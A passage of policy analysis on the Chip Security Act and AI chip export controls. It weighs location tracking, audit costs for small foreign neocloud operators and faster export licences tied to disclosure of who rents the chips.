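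Some industry groups fear that location requirements would hurt American sales abroad. Companies that back the Chip Security Act disagree, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, and supporters expect that sellers could supply countries such as Malaysia with less fear that the chips would end up in China. The CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly or allow large-scale diversion. This argument is convincing for smuggling but less so for renting, because a data centre's location does not reveal who its tenants are.

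The complaint about competition is the strongest. American-headquartered companies are already exempt from the licence for the five countries. Under the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, they might also be able to certify their own chips, while a Singaporean neocloud would need audits or timed checks. A customer that wants 400 chips next month may well choose the company that can get them without waiting.

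For a small company, the cost of compliance probably matters much less than speed of delivery. If an annual audit cost $100,000, that would be about $83 a chip for the neocloud with 1,200 chips and $1 a chip for an operator with 100,000. The small company could bear this, since $83 is less than 0.3 percent of the price of an H100.

American companies may be easier to supervise, but regulators would still need to know who rents from them. The largest American cloud companies have not disclosed how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies.

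The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act suggests faster licences for chips with better security mechanisms. BIS could also offer faster licences to any foreign neocloud that opens its lease records to auditors. A small honest operator could then lose less time to its American competitors, and BIS would get the tenants' names.
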